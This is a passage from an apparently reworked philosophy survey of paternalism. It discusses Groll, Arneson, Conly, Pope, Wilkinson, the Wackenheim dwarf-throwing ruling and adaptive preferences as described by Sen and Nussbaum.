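This improves on a theory that finds the insult in the belief itself, because nobody has to pretend to agree with another person's choice. Bob's doctor may think that he is making a terrible mistake, and tell him so, as long as she does not treat his mistake as grounds for operating. Quong could accept much of this, since he was also writing about acts rather than private opinions. But he would then have to explain why acting on a true belief about someone demeans them when holding it does not. Enoch's answer relies on autonomy, which Quong had hoped to avoid.

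### How a doctor can obey Bob and still disrespect him

In his 2012 paper on Bob, Groll introduces a second patient, Carl, who needs the same tube. Carl is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks and benefits, and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor. He has never been competent, so he has left no instructions from a clearer time. But he knows the tube requires surgery, and he absolutely refuses it. A surrogate has to decide for him.

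Suppose the surrogate decides against the tube because Carl's refusal outweighs all her other considerations combined. She may be thinking of what it would do to him to be held down and cut open. Groll suggests she may also think it good in itself for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can, even though he falls short of medical competence. Either way, she is asking what is best for Carl, and his will counts most in her answer. Groll calls a will that counts in this way *substantially decisive*.

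Bob's will should be *structurally decisive*, meaning that it settles the question without anyone weighing it. When Bob refuses, he in effect gives an order that only he is entitled to give, and such an order is supposed to silence considerations about his good, not outweigh them. Groll illustrates this by comparing orders with expert opinions. If I know an expert's claim is false, the fact that the expert made it gives me no reason to believe it, but Bob's demand gives me a reason to comply even if I know that no good will come of it.

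Suppose Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. Using invented numbers, she scores the benefit of the tube at 8 and the good to Bob of having his way at 10. She leaves him alone because he wants her to, but she would have operated if a better technique had raised the benefit to 12. In Groll's version, she tells Bob that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, and Bob protests, "It was not your decision to make!"

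Many definitions of paternalism require the paternalist to act against the person's will. On Groll's alternative, A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive, even if the act happens to match what B wants. For example, Ernest secretly hopes that his friend Sabina will pay off his debt without consulting him. She does, but only because it never occurs to her to wonder what he wants.

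The compliant doctor doesn't interfere with anything, so on the usual definition she isn't a paternalist. Groll doesn't mind what people call her, as long as they see that she has failed to respect Bob. She did what he asked only because her own assessment favored it, so he did not have the final say over his own body. That is true even though the failure may look very small, since he got what he asked for and would never have noticed if she had kept quiet.

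Groll's distinction is also useful in clinical practice. At the medical ethics conferences he used to attend, some clinicians held that an incompetent patient's current wishes count for nothing, while others wanted to respect them much as they would anyone's. He thinks each side was partly right. Clinicians don't have to obey Carl's refusal as an order, but it may still matter enough to his good to settle what they should do.

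### When is it impermissible?

By Groll's definition, Carl's surrogate is a paternalist too, though she does nothing wrong. Groll therefore needs to explain when paternalism is impermissible, and he considers two accounts.

The authority account holds that overriding someone's will is impermissible when that person has the right to decide. Bob has that right, but Carl does not. Eleanor's case is a problem for this account. She owns a large company and wants to ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria, purely for her employees' health. She surveys the employees, finds that they unanimously oppose the ban, and imposes it anyway. Groll expects many readers to object, although they would not mind if she had imposed the ban to save money. But it sounds odd to say that employees have a right to trans fats. A defender of the account has to say that anyone with an intact will may demand that others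 not make decisions *solely* for that person's good.

Even that may not be enough. Zella owns a similar company, and her employees petition her for the same ban because they think it would be good for them. She agrees and introduces it. She gives their wishes great weight but doesn't think she needs their permission. Groll thinks Zella does nothing wrong. But her employees are as competent as Eleanor's, so differences in authority cannot explain why only Eleanor is at fault.

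Groll therefore prefers the sound judgment account. On this account, paternalism is objectionable when the paternalist refuses to defer to a person with an intact will partly because she expects that person to fail to use their capacity for good judgment. Eleanor expects this of her staff, but Zella does not. The surrogate doesn't expect it of Carl either, since he lacks the capacity and so cannot fail to use it.

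Enoch's question arises again here. Eleanor may have good evidence that her employees will eat badly. Groll admits that people often make bad choices that others can predict, and that most of us still think it wrong to step in. He does not try to explain why, which he calls a hard question that would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable.

It might be better to give up Groll's verdict on Zella. She resembles the doctor who did what Bob wanted only after adding up the benefits, and she would have turned her employees down for their own good if she had thought the ban was bad for them. Groll mentions that some readers will object to her acting as a benevolent overseer, and if they are right, the authority account survives. The remaining difference between the two cases is that Bob's body belongs to him, while the cafeteria belongs to Zella, which may be why her attitude seems so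 harmless.

Groll's later work moves in this direction. In *Paternalism and Rights* he imagines Fatima, whose love of loud concerts is destroying her hearing. Her friend Rob knows that she will take his car to the next one, with or without permission, so he hides his keys. Rob violates none of her property rights, but Groll argues that he violates a different right. Competent people have a right that nobody else act solely or overridingly for the sake of their good without authorisation. Presents and charitable gifts don't normally violate this right, because givers reasonably presume that the recipient wants them.

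This finally gives Bob a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's low opinion of him. But it assumes a broad right, and the main evidence for that right comes from cases like Rob's, where many people will feel that he may do as he likes with his keys.

### Whose values supply the standard

A paternalist may reply that she is holding the person to his own judgment, not imposing hers. Ben-Moshe gives the most careful version of this reply in *Internal and External Paternalism*.

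His main example is Mr. R., a married father of three who breaks his neck in a riding accident and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later he asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. He is competent and understands his prognosis. Two years earlier, though, he had imagined this kind of accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse because Mr. R. is not himself.

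Ben-Moshe contrasts the intern with a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness during an operation because society considers such religious beliefs mistaken. The physician is an external paternalist because his standard comes from outside the patient's values. The intern is an internal paternalist because she measures Mr. R.'s present judgment against the judgments of his "true" self, meaning his deepest and most stable commitments, or of his "ideal" self, meaning what he would value with more imagination or consistency. She would find evidence of the true self mostly in his past. Evidence of the ideal self might be a contradiction in what he wants now, for instance if he asks to die at once but also says that he most wants to see his son get married next year.

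Ben-Moshe links this to Shiffrin's idea of substitution. An external paternalist replaces the patient's judgments with her own or other people's, while an internal paternalist replaces them with the judgments the patient would make under better conditions. That seems less arrogant, and Ben-Moshe concludes that internal paternalism is easier to justify.

But he recognizes that a patient may resent unwanted treatment just as much when his doctors impose it in the name of his ideal self. He responds by asking whether the patient could come to accept that standard by thinking it over. If so, the doctors may hold off while the patient thinks, without undermining his ability to do so. If Mr. R. talks the matter through over a long period and still wants to die, they should accept that this may be what he really values. If they don't, they are probably just projecting their own values onto him.

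With this condition, internal paternalism comes close to soft paternalism, as Ben-Moshe suggests. It still goes further than Feinberg would, because Mr. R. is informed and competent. Calling the intern's plan merely not granting a request makes it sound gentler than it is, since a machine would keep pumping air into a man who has asked people to stop.

The distinction matters less in the other cases. Nothing in Groll's description suggests that Bob's refusal conflicts with values he held before his stroke, so an internal paternalist has little basis for overriding it. The hungry woman lives by the custom she defends, and on any ordinary reading of the evidence, her true self supports it. To justify overriding her, an outsider would have to appeal to an ideal self that she has never shown any sign of becoming, and that ideal would be hard to distinguish from the outsider's own values.

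### Protecting freedom instead of autonomy

Nearly everyone discussed so far gives Bob more protection than Carl. Liberals commonly defend this by saying that rights do not protect defective choices, such as those of people who are confused, coerced or incompetent. This lets them believe in inviolable rights and still approve of some paternalism. *The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), a Princeton dissertation, argues that this reconciliation fails. Liberals who defend it disagree about what makes a choice defective, but they all assume that the liberal ideal is autonomy, which only rational creatures can have. The dissertation replaces autonomy with freedom, which it says children, animals and mentally incompetent people can also have, and which is worth protecting even when they choose badly or irrationally.

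The idea has a precedent in Mill. Cholbi (2016) finds two competing answers in Mill's harm principle to the question of what paternalism targets, and one of them is liberty, understood as being able to act as one desires. Carl and the driver who never fastens her belt both have liberty in this sense, and neither would have to pass a test of voluntariness before others were obliged to leave them alone. Officials could no longer use such a test as a pretext, and Grill's puzzle about a sudden jump at the threshold would not arise without a threshold.

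If only consent can justify interference, it seems that a bystander may not seize a man who is about to fall through the rotten planks of a bridge. *The Duty Against Paternalism* answers this objection by allowing consent to come afterwards. The bystander may seize the man, and if he then agrees to what she did, his agreement justifies it.

This is ingenious, but it means the bystander cannot know when she acts whether she has a justification. It also gives paternalists an incentive to produce the agreement themselves, perhaps by keeping a patient sedated until he stops objecting. And some creatures can never consent, such as a dog that struggles while a vet vaccinates it. The dissertation responds that anyone who approves of paternalism in such cases is judging it by its consequences and has left liberalism behind. That is consistent, but most people would give up this version of liberalism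 rather than stop vaccinating dogs.

There are also less drastic ways to explain why defective choices matter. In *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, Lillehammer asks why anyone should seek the consent of a person whose choices are a poor guide to her interests. Asking may help her to acquire or recover the ability to decide, or slow its loss. Ignoring her may also make her distressed and harder to help. Lillehammer notes that these reasons don't cover some cases, such as advanced dementia, where improvement is impossible. Together with Groll's account of Carl, they still explain much of what is wrong with ignoring a confused patient, without giving her a veto.

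### Absolute bars and reasons that can lose

Almost all of these philosophers think that paternalism is wrong only *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Quong's view fits this easily, because even a serious insult can be justified to save a life. Shiffrin's objection can also be outweighed, although much depends on how stringent a person's right to control her own affairs is. Ben-Moshe's distinction by itself only makes some interventions harder to justify than others. *The Duty Against Paternalism*, however, absolutely prohibits interference to which the person never consents.

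Enoch and Groll (2012) are harder to classify. Both say that paternalism is only pro tanto wrong, but van Oosterum argues that they are not entitled to this claim. He adapts Arneson's case of Tom, a young man who has lost a job he wanted, or perhaps a rabbit he wanted to adopt, and wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. Tom is competent, isn't mentally ill, and knows that he will probably change his mind. Van Oosterum thinks it is permissible for Tom's friends to stop him.

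However, if Tom's autonomy excludes his own good as a reason for action, it does so no matter how much good is at stake, because an excluding reason isn't weighed against the reasons it excludes. His friends would then have to let him die. If they may act for his good when enough is at stake, they are weighing it against his autonomy, so it hasn't been excluded.

According to van Oosterum, the philosopher Jonathan Parry is in a worse position. Parry holds that competent people have a power over their own good like the power they have over their property, and can make it inadmissible as a justification for what others do to them. He might say that Tom's friends act rightly even though they wrong Tom, like someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a person hit by a car. But helping the injured person justifies breaking the promise, while the only available justification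 for what Tom's friends do is Tom's own good, which he has made inadmissible.

Enoch and Groll could avoid this problem by limiting what a person's will can exclude. Raz allowed for such limits. In his example, Colin promises his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the boy's interests, but the promise doesn't stop him from considering justice to other people. Van Oosterum finds it arbitrary to exempt suicide, or harm above some threshold, just to get the right answer about Tom. That objection seems too quick, because authority often has limits that nobody can derive from a formula. A manager's instructions settle what a clerk does all day, without any weighing, but they don't oblige him to stay at his desk in a fire. However, a limit set by the amount of harm would bring back the sudden jump that Grill complained of in Feinberg.

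Van Oosterum would rather drop exclusion and weigh a person's good directly against her autonomy. Other facts can strengthen or weaken either reason. The rest of Tom's life strengthens the reason to stop him, and the reason to leave him alone is weak because his choice doesn't mean much even to him.

Like Grill's sliding scale, this approach means Bob's refusal could be overridden, since his life is also at stake and his refusal expresses no deep commitment either. Someone who weighs the reasons this way can point out that Tom expects to change his mind. But she would have to say that Bob's doctor may operate if the tube became safe enough and its benefits large enough.

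## The view that a person's good can outweigh her consent

Hard paternalists weigh a person's good against his autonomy, as van Oosterum wants to do in Tom's case. They hold that a person's good sometimes outweighs even his voluntary and informed choice. They don't have to think paternalism is usually a good idea. Arneson claims only that it can be acceptable and is now and then required.

### Why Arneson gave up the ban

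Arneson argues against the claim that nothing can outweigh a right against paternalism. Every right protects some interest, and a violation may damage that interest badly or hardly at all. It does little damage to steal a spare shirt button, or to shoot a man for target practice when he has fallen from a skyscraper and has two seconds to live, though these acts violate the right against theft and the right not to be killed. Similarly, a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both interfere with people for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away almost none of their control over their lives. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right when the interference is that slight and a great deal of the person's good is at stake.

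Arneson also thinks that Feinberg, who protected only choices that are voluntary enough, faces objections from two sides. A hard anti-paternalist would protect any choice by a competent, uncoerced adult, however muddled. Feinberg compared a person's sovereignty with a nation's, and Arneson argues that this comparison favours the hard anti-paternalist. If Mexico based its economic policy on delusions, nobody would think the United States was entitled to send in troops to correct them. Feinberg therefore has to explain why a policeman may step in when an individual has her facts wrong. He can't reply that she might ruin herself, since he lets people ruin themselves if they do it voluntarily enough. He has to hold that the degree of voluntariness matters enormously in itself. Arneson calls this a fetish, because a lucky person can have a splendid life without ever making a choice that is highly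 voluntary by Feinberg's standard, and an unlucky person can deliberate carefully every time and still suffer a long series of disasters.

That is true, but Feinberg argued that people have the right to make their own voluntary choices, not that those choices turn out well. To persuade someone who agrees with him, Arneson needs a case in which a voluntary choice plainly ought to be overridden.

Arneson gives the example of a law that requires people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg defended such laws without appealing to hard paternalism. He argued that without the law, some walkers would thoughtlessly dress like deer, public hospitals would have to pay to treat the wounded, and hunters would suffer from having shot somebody. Arneson removes these reasons one at a time. Suppose that everyone knows the danger, that walkers without red clothing must buy insurance,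 and that hunters take due care and feel no guilt if they shoot someone who chose the risk. The law would then protect only thrill-seekers who enjoy the danger. Arneson still finds it obviously sensible, and concludes that its main purpose was always the walkers' own safety.

Many readers will agree with him about the woods. But if they would never stop a mountaineer, Ten's complaint about seat belts applies to them too, because they are judging which thrills are worth risking death for.

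### The duty not to waste a life

Arneson makes judgments of this kind openly, and calls Tom the Pouting Young Adult. He wants to prevent Tom's suicide but permit that of a dying patient whose pain no drug can relieve. Feinberg has to say that Tom and the patient have the same right to kill themselves. Kant condemned even the patient's suicide, because he thought the capacity to reason has a value that no relief from pain can match.

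He proposes a secular version of the sanctity of life. Being alive is normally a precious opportunity, and each person has a duty to make something worthwhile of it, for herself or for others. The duty weakens as the opportunity shrinks, and it can vanish in terminal illness or extreme old age. On this view a person is more like a sentry than the outright owner of her life. She may not leave her post on a whim, but she may leave it when staying would achieve nothing.

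If Tom owed this duty only to other people, stopping him would not be paternalistic. Arneson therefore imagines Robinson Crusoe facing Tom's choice on an island where he can do nothing for anyone else. He thinks Crusoe, too, must not throw his life away for a frivolous reason. The duty is vague, and Arneson accepts coercion only when somebody fails in it egregiously. Bob's refusal of his feeding tube, after considering the risks of surgery, hardly seems an egregious failure.

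Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, grants that the proposal fits most people's intuitions about such cases. But he argues that it needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, on which something can be good for a person because it meets an ideal, regardless of what she wants. Edmundson allows that this drawback may be worth accepting, but he thinks Feinberg saw its size as a powerful case against paternalism.

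For Feinberg, a person's interests depend mainly on what she wants for its own sake, even if that is counting the blades of grass on courthouse lawns. Arneson thinks this account makes it easier for Feinberg to put rights first, since ignoring a person's good seems less serious if her good is merely getting what she wants. Someone who rejects the account has to say which lives count as wasted, and officials will have to apply that answer to hermits and gamblers as well as to Tom. Edmundson's reply does not refute Arneson's verdict on Tom, but it shows that the verdict requires a whole theory of the good life.

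### An ideology of the good choosers

Another of Arneson's arguments depends less on exotic cases. Some people choose much better than others, largely because of their genes and upbringing. A rule that removes a bad option may do a lot for people who would have taken it and almost nothing for those who wouldn't. People who choose badly also tend to be worse off already, so anyone who gives extra weight to helping the worse off has a further reason to favour such rules. Arneson suspects that anti-paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers".

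Voigt's *Paternalism and equality* examines this argument through a proposal about medical research. In 2009 Lynn Jansen and Steven Wall argued that regulators should keep competent adults out of some trials even when they consent. The ban would cover trials of treatments whose risks are out of proportion to the benefit for the patient, and trials with no therapeutic aim that carry more than minimal risk. They reasoned that some volunteers are rash, trust authority too much, or misunderstand what they are told. Loose rules, on this view, suit people who can tell a reasonable trial from a bad one but leave the others worse off.

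As Voigt points out, the argument works only if the inequality that the ban prevents would have been unfair. Many egalitarians, once including Arneson, hold that people who end up worse off through their own voluntary choices have no complaint of unfairness. Jansen and Wall answer that society is responsible for the options it allows, so if it licenses gambling houses knowing they will ruin many people, the result can be unfair even if the gamblers are responsible for their losses. Voigt disagrees, arguing that if the gamblers are responsible in the sense that makes their losses fair, a society with those losses is no less fair than one without them.

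She prefers Arneson's own answer, that people don't deserve credit or blame for most of their ability to plan. A volunteer may consent voluntarily enough that turning her away is hard paternalism, but it may still be bad luck that she is someone who consents to such things. This seems right, but Voigt notes that on the stricter versions of the theory few real choices, if any, make an inequality fair, so egalitarians would have a reason to interfere almost everywhere.

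Sarah Edwards and James Wilson objected in 2012 that a volunteer may fully understand a dangerous trial and join it to help other people. Jansen and Wall had expected this objection and argued that no workable rule could separate altruists from people who choose badly, and that accepting some risks violates a person's duty to respect herself, whatever her motive. Voigt calls the claim about self-respect controversial and says Jansen and Wall don't fully defend it. She suggests instead that if some people are more altruistic than others by luck, their sacrifices may be an unfair disadvantage.

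That suggestion gives an outsider a reason to object when the woman goes hungry for her husband and sons. But it would also make much ordinary generosity unjust. In a footnote, Arneson draws a more useful distinction between sacrifices that do others enough good to be reasonable and imprudence that brings them no compensating benefit. A volunteer in an important trial could be making a reasonable sacrifice, but the hungry woman probably isn't, because her family already eats far more than it needs.

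Equality also affects the choice of method. Voigt notes that when tobacco is taxed, poor smokers may pay the higher price and go on smoking, so they lose money and gain no health. Someone who cares mainly about equality might therefore prefer a ban, though people usually think a tax is gentler.

Voigt's most serious worry is that the argument is insulting. Jansen and Wall reply that a general rule singles nobody out, so no volunteer has to conclude that regulators doubt her judgment in particular. Voigt is not satisfied, because a volunteer who finds the trial closed still learns that somebody thinks she chose badly, while a person who never wanted to join does not. Making people's lives go better may therefore involve treating some of them as inferiors, and Voigt does not claim to know how to settle that conflict.

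### Conly and the mistakes that everyone makes

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) softens the insult of paternalism by including herself among the people who choose badly. She imagines a man about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink. She tells him what it is and he doesn't believe her, so she grabs his arm. She argues that governments face many situations that are essentially the same, because psychologists have found that people reason badly in predictable ways.

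People give too little weight to the distant future. Most think they drive better than average and are less likely than average to get food poisoning. They take on more than they can finish, fail, and do it again. Conly argues that telling people about these biases doesn't help much, because they can't tell when a bias is affecting them. A belief can feel certain merely because it is familiar and everyone around them shares it. People often learn from experience too late, as when a smoker learns from a diagnosis of lung cancer.

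The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler recommend nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any of them. An employer can enrol staff in a good pension plan unless they opt out, and a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level and pork rinds on the bottom shelf. Conly has no moral objection to nudges, but denies that they respect people's reasoning more than bans do, since nudges work by exploiting people's biases. Nudges also fail the people who most need help. The bottom shelf is supposed to deter everyone except customers with a good reason for wanting pork rinds, but the people who bend down for them are those with the strongest cravings, including some with heart disease.

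So she would make cigarettes illegal, preferably by stopping companies from producing them rather than by punishing smokers. As evidence that gentler methods had failed, she noted that about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked after decades of warnings and taxes. That rate has since roughly halved without a ban, although many people now vape, so she seems to have underestimated what gentler methods could achieve over time.

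Conly would let the state coerce people for their own good only on four conditions:

1. the activity really does conflict with the person's own long-term ends;
2. the measure works, both in stopping the activity and in achieving what stopping it was for;
3. its benefits exceed its costs, including psychological costs;
4. it is the most efficient way of preventing the activity.

New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants is her clearest example. These fats cause heart disease, and since other fats taste as good, hardly anyone would miss them. The city first spent a year asking restaurants to stop using them, with no overall effect. The ban then cut the share of restaurants using them from half to under 2 per cent. She is much more hesitant about banning sugary soda, because people love it.

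Conly's first condition confines her argument to mistakes about means. She rejects perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better for people whatever they prefer. She considers a man who lies stoned in a basement watching bad sitcoms and is entirely content. She finds no convincing account of why his life would be going badly if he has what he wants, though many philosophers say it is. She thinks the state may only help people to reach their own goals. Even if Arneson could show that someone's aims were worthless, Conly would still leave that person alone.

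It is harder to say whether Conly would leave the motorcyclist alone. A rider who really cares more about feeling the wind than about protecting her head isn't choosing the wrong means to her ends. But Conly doubts that knowing the figures is enough to make a rider informed. She says many riders "sort of know" the danger without vividly imagining life with a head injury. She also says that people's choices of unhealthy food don't always show what they value.

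This is plausible for smokers, most of whom, she says, wish they had never started. But an argument about means could easily turn into one about ends here. If choices are not reliable evidence of what a person values, a paternalist needs other evidence, such as the person's regrets or other plans, and must be willing to accept it even when it counts against intervening. Suppose a rider has nursed a friend through a brain injury and still rides without a helmet. It would be hard to argue that she doesn't appreciate the risk, so a helmet law overrides her ends.

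### Pope's conditions and the helmet

Pope wanted lawmakers to admit when they override voluntary choices. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, says when they may. He holds that hard paternalism is justified if and only if:

1. there is strong evidence that all the other conditions hold;
2. the aim is to protect the person from significant harm;
3. her autonomy interest in the conduct is low, or it is high but irrational;
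4. no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative would achieve the aim;
5. the restriction is very likely to work;
6. the harm it prevents outweighs any harm it causes;
7. it restricts her no more than necessary.

A helmet law easily satisfies the second condition, and it satisfies the fifth if helmets prevent most of the injuries. The fourth requires the state to show that safety campaigns would not be enough. The seventh rules out banning motorcycles, and might even require an exemption for riders who prove that they understand the danger.

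Under the third condition, the answer depends on how much riding bareheaded matters to the rider. Someone who rides to work and finds a helmet a nuisance has little at stake, so the state may make her wear one. Someone who has built her life around riding bareheaded has a lot at stake, and the state may override her only if her attachment to it is irrational. She understands the risk, so ignorance can't be what makes it irrational. If it is irrational because it conflicts with her other aims, Pope's test gives much the same answer as Conly's. If it is irrational because riding bareheaded isn't worth wanting, Pope needs the kind of theory that Edmundson thought had such serious drawbacks. Either way, the first condition requires strong evidence about what riders care about, which legislators seldom have.

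The sixth condition requires someone to compare gains and losses. Suppose that, over a lifetime of riding, a helmet removes a 2 per cent chance of an injury that would deprive the rider of 10,000 good days. The helmet's expected benefit is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 good days. The other figures, also invented, measure her losses in good days too.

| | Commuter | Devoted rider |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of the helmet | +200 | +200 |
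| Pleasure lost by wearing it | −60 | −250 |
| Resentment at the compulsion | −40 | −40 |
| Total | +100 | −90 |

On these figures the state should compel the commuter and leave the devoted rider alone, but it can't easily write a separate law for each. If there are nine commuters to every devoted rider, then in each group of ten, a law for everyone gives the commuters a total gain of 900 and the devoted rider a loss of 90, for a net gain of 810.

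The figure for pleasure is the easiest to get wrong. If the commuter agreed that wearing a helmet meant giving up 60 to gain 200, she would presumably wear one already. An official who writes down 60 is therefore saying that she either has miscalculated or lacks the willpower to act on her own calculation.

Feinberg would have had the deeper objection that the table omits the fact that the decision was the rider's. He could say this while accepting every figure in the table, since each concerns her welfare. Critics of weighing deny that this fact can be given a quantity. Resentment can't stand in for it, because a rider who doesn't mind the law has lost the decision just as completely as one who does. In *Harm to Self* Feinberg held that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept", so even a trivial interference violates it. Groll's claim that Bob's will should settle the question without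 anyone weighing it has the same effect.

Pope found that Feinberg later conceded, in the last volume of his treatise (1988), that a person's good always counts as a reason to restrict her, though it rarely if ever outweighs her autonomy. Feinberg admitted that giving it no weight was too extreme to be plausible. After that concession, he and Pope disagree largely about how much weight to give sovereignty. If the weight is 5,000, no helmet law could be justified, but a policeman might still be justified in restraining Tom.

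### Protecting a future self

One might avoid this weighing by arguing that the person who gets hurt is not quite the person who chose. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, builds on Derek Parfit, who thought that a person's continued existence consists in physical links and psychological ones, such as memories, beliefs and traits of character. These links vary in strength, so someone may be only loosely connected to the person she will be in fifty years. Parfit compared future selves to future generations, who cannot vote and so need special protection. He concluded that others ought to prevent a person from doing to her future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else.

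Wilkinson applies this to three patients, all of them competent:

- James, in his late fifties and in poor health, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes that it contains a microchip.
- Jenny is pregnant, and her baby is lying across the womb. She insists on giving birth at home, far from a hospital, with no professional present.
- John, now fifty, signed a refusal of resuscitation in his twenties, when a novel had inspired him to make decisions by rolling dice. He never looked at the form again, and he has just collapsed at a party.

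Nobody would let John's husband roll dice to decide whether to call an ambulance. Wilkinson asks why John's younger self should have more power over John than his husband does.

His answer depends on two kinds of reason. The moral reason against causing harm stays equally strong however far off the harm is. A person's self-interested reasons, as she sees them, weaken as her links to the affected future self weaken. When the harm is close, Wilkinson defers to her own view of her interests. When it will fall on a distant self, the moral reason may outweigh that view. The case for overriding John is therefore strong. Mill's principle protects James in the usual way, because he could fall ill within weeks. Jenny's case falls in between, because becoming a parent or losing a baby can change someone profoundly in a short time.

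Even so, Wilkinson would not force a caesarean on Jenny. If Cain refuses to give part of his liver to his dying brother Abel, doctors may not take it from him, even though Abel will suffer as a result. Wilkinson therefore limits his principle to what others could justifiably prevent a person from doing to somebody else. This limit also protects Bob from being given the tube, since that requires surgery.

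In *Paternalism, with and without identity*, Saunders replies to Wilkinson with a dilemma. If the present and future selves are different people, protecting one from the other may be permissible, but it isn't paternalism. If they are the same person, it is paternalism, but nobody can justify it by saying that they are distinct. Saunders allows that Wilkinson may escape the dilemma by appealing to Parfit's view that the links between present and future selves come in degrees. Wilkinson also says he could just as well have called such interventions non-paternalistic, so the dilemma challenges his use of the word "paternalism" more than his conclusion.

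A more serious problem is that the theory can be more lenient towards choices that kill quickly than towards choices that leave a person alive and injured, a result that Wilkinson admits is surprising. If James dies of COVID-19 next month, there will never be a distant James to protect, but if he survives with brain damage there may be. The theory would also give a rider's possible brain injury more weight than her possible death, and it doesn't support restraining Tom. It works best for slow harms, such as those that a boy who takes up smoking will suffer fifty years later. John's case is convincing too, but perhaps for the simpler reason that a form he filled in by rolling dice and then forgot for decades is poor evidence of what he wants now.

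### The man who wanted to be thrown

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money in nightclubs by wearing protective gear and letting people throw him. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned one of these shows. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the ban in 1995. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors must protect, and that Wackenheim's willingness to take part made no difference.

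He complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. He said that the ban discriminated against him and had put him out of work, and that dignity consists in having a job. In 2002 the Committee rejected his discrimination claim. It accepted that the ban applied only to people with dwarfism because only they could be thrown, and that France had acted for reasons of public order and dignity, without any abusive purpose.

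The ban interfered with Wackenheim's livelihood against his will. Whether it was paternalistic depends on whom the protection of dignity was meant to benefit. If the reason was that being a projectile made his own life worse, whatever he thought, the ban was hard paternalism about his ends. If the reason was that nobody should treat a human being like that, it was legal moralism. And if the shows encouraged people to mock or attack other people with dwarfism, stopping them would be an ordinary case of preventing harm to others. The court's appeal to public order suggests that his welfare was not its main concern.

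*Paternalistic Interventions* (Fernández Núñez, 2025) uses the Wackenheim case to illustrate how readers can find several justifications in a single ruling. In his view, justified paternalism always depends on a flaw in the person's deliberation and takes account of how she sees herself or would like to see herself, while moralists and perfectionists can ignore both. The French court did not base its decision on any error in Wackenheim's thinking, and Wackenheim saw himself as a man with a job.

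Conly's first condition would rule out banning the shows, because they served the performer's own ends. To justify the ban, Pope would have to count the indignity itself as a significant harm, since protective gear removed much of the physical danger. Even Arneson's duty not to waste one's life seems to give the state no grounds for stopping someone from earning a living this way. The ban's defenders would do better to look for evidence that the shows made life worse for other people with dwarfism, who had not consented to them.

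## The view that people adapted to deprivation misjudge their interests

Wackenheim defended a job that he might never have wanted if other employers had made him better offers. His preference for it may have been adaptive, meaning that a lack of better options shaped it. Most of Conly's smokers would admit that they made a mistake, but someone who has adapted to having very little may not see one. The more completely she has adapted, the more sincerely she will say that she is content.

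### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in the early 1980s. His model was the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's situation has changed what he wants without his noticing, and Elster thought this unconscious process made the new preference irrational. He did not object to character planning, in which a person recognises what is out of reach and deliberately trains herself to want something else.

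Other philosophers also use the fable of the fox and the grapes but find a different fault in the fox's new preference. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Begon mentions Luc Bovens, who thinks the trouble is that the preference doesn't fit the fox's other beliefs, such as his views on how sweet fruit should be. Ben Colburn thinks the process that forms the preference must be one that works only while the person is unaware of it.

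The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people adapt unconsciously all the time and are often better for it. A child stops wanting to fly like a bird, an adult stops dreaming of being the best opera singer, and nobody distrusts their new preferences. Elster's test can also be too lenient. Suppose the hungry woman saw as a girl that she would never get a full plate and trained herself not to want one. Elster would accept her preference because it came from character planning, but that would do little to reassure people who worry about her.

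### Sen's widows and widowers

The economist Amartya Sen was interested more in what a government can learn from people's contentment than in how they come to be content. His best-known evidence is how widows and widowers in India described their health in 1944, after the Bengal famine. As Begon reports Sen's figures, 48.5 per cent of the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and the illnesses it causes.

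In a district with 200 widowers and 200 widows, those percentages would give 97 complaints from the men and 5 from the women. An official who sent doctors wherever people were dissatisfied would send nearly all of them to the men. Welfarism is the view that only people's welfare matters in judging a policy, and Sen used the figures against versions of it that measure welfare by satisfaction or reported preferences. Women who expect little food and poor health are satisfied with less, so a welfarist of this kind would give them less.

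The figures don't establish that the widows misjudged their own interests. A widow who called her health good may have believed it, compared herself with other widows, or thought it improper to complain. Sen's argument works in all these cases, because the widow's answer is a bad guide to whether she needs a doctor. But she was mistaken about her health only if she believed her answer, and even then she may not have preferred being ill.

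### Nussbaum's list

Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging how people fare by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Nussbaum listed central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and emotional attachment. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) admits that the list conflicts with many preferences that women seem to have about their own lives, as well as with men's preferences about women.

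One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and were never promoted. Jayamma didn't protest, and Nussbaum thought she didn't even feel wronged. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor.

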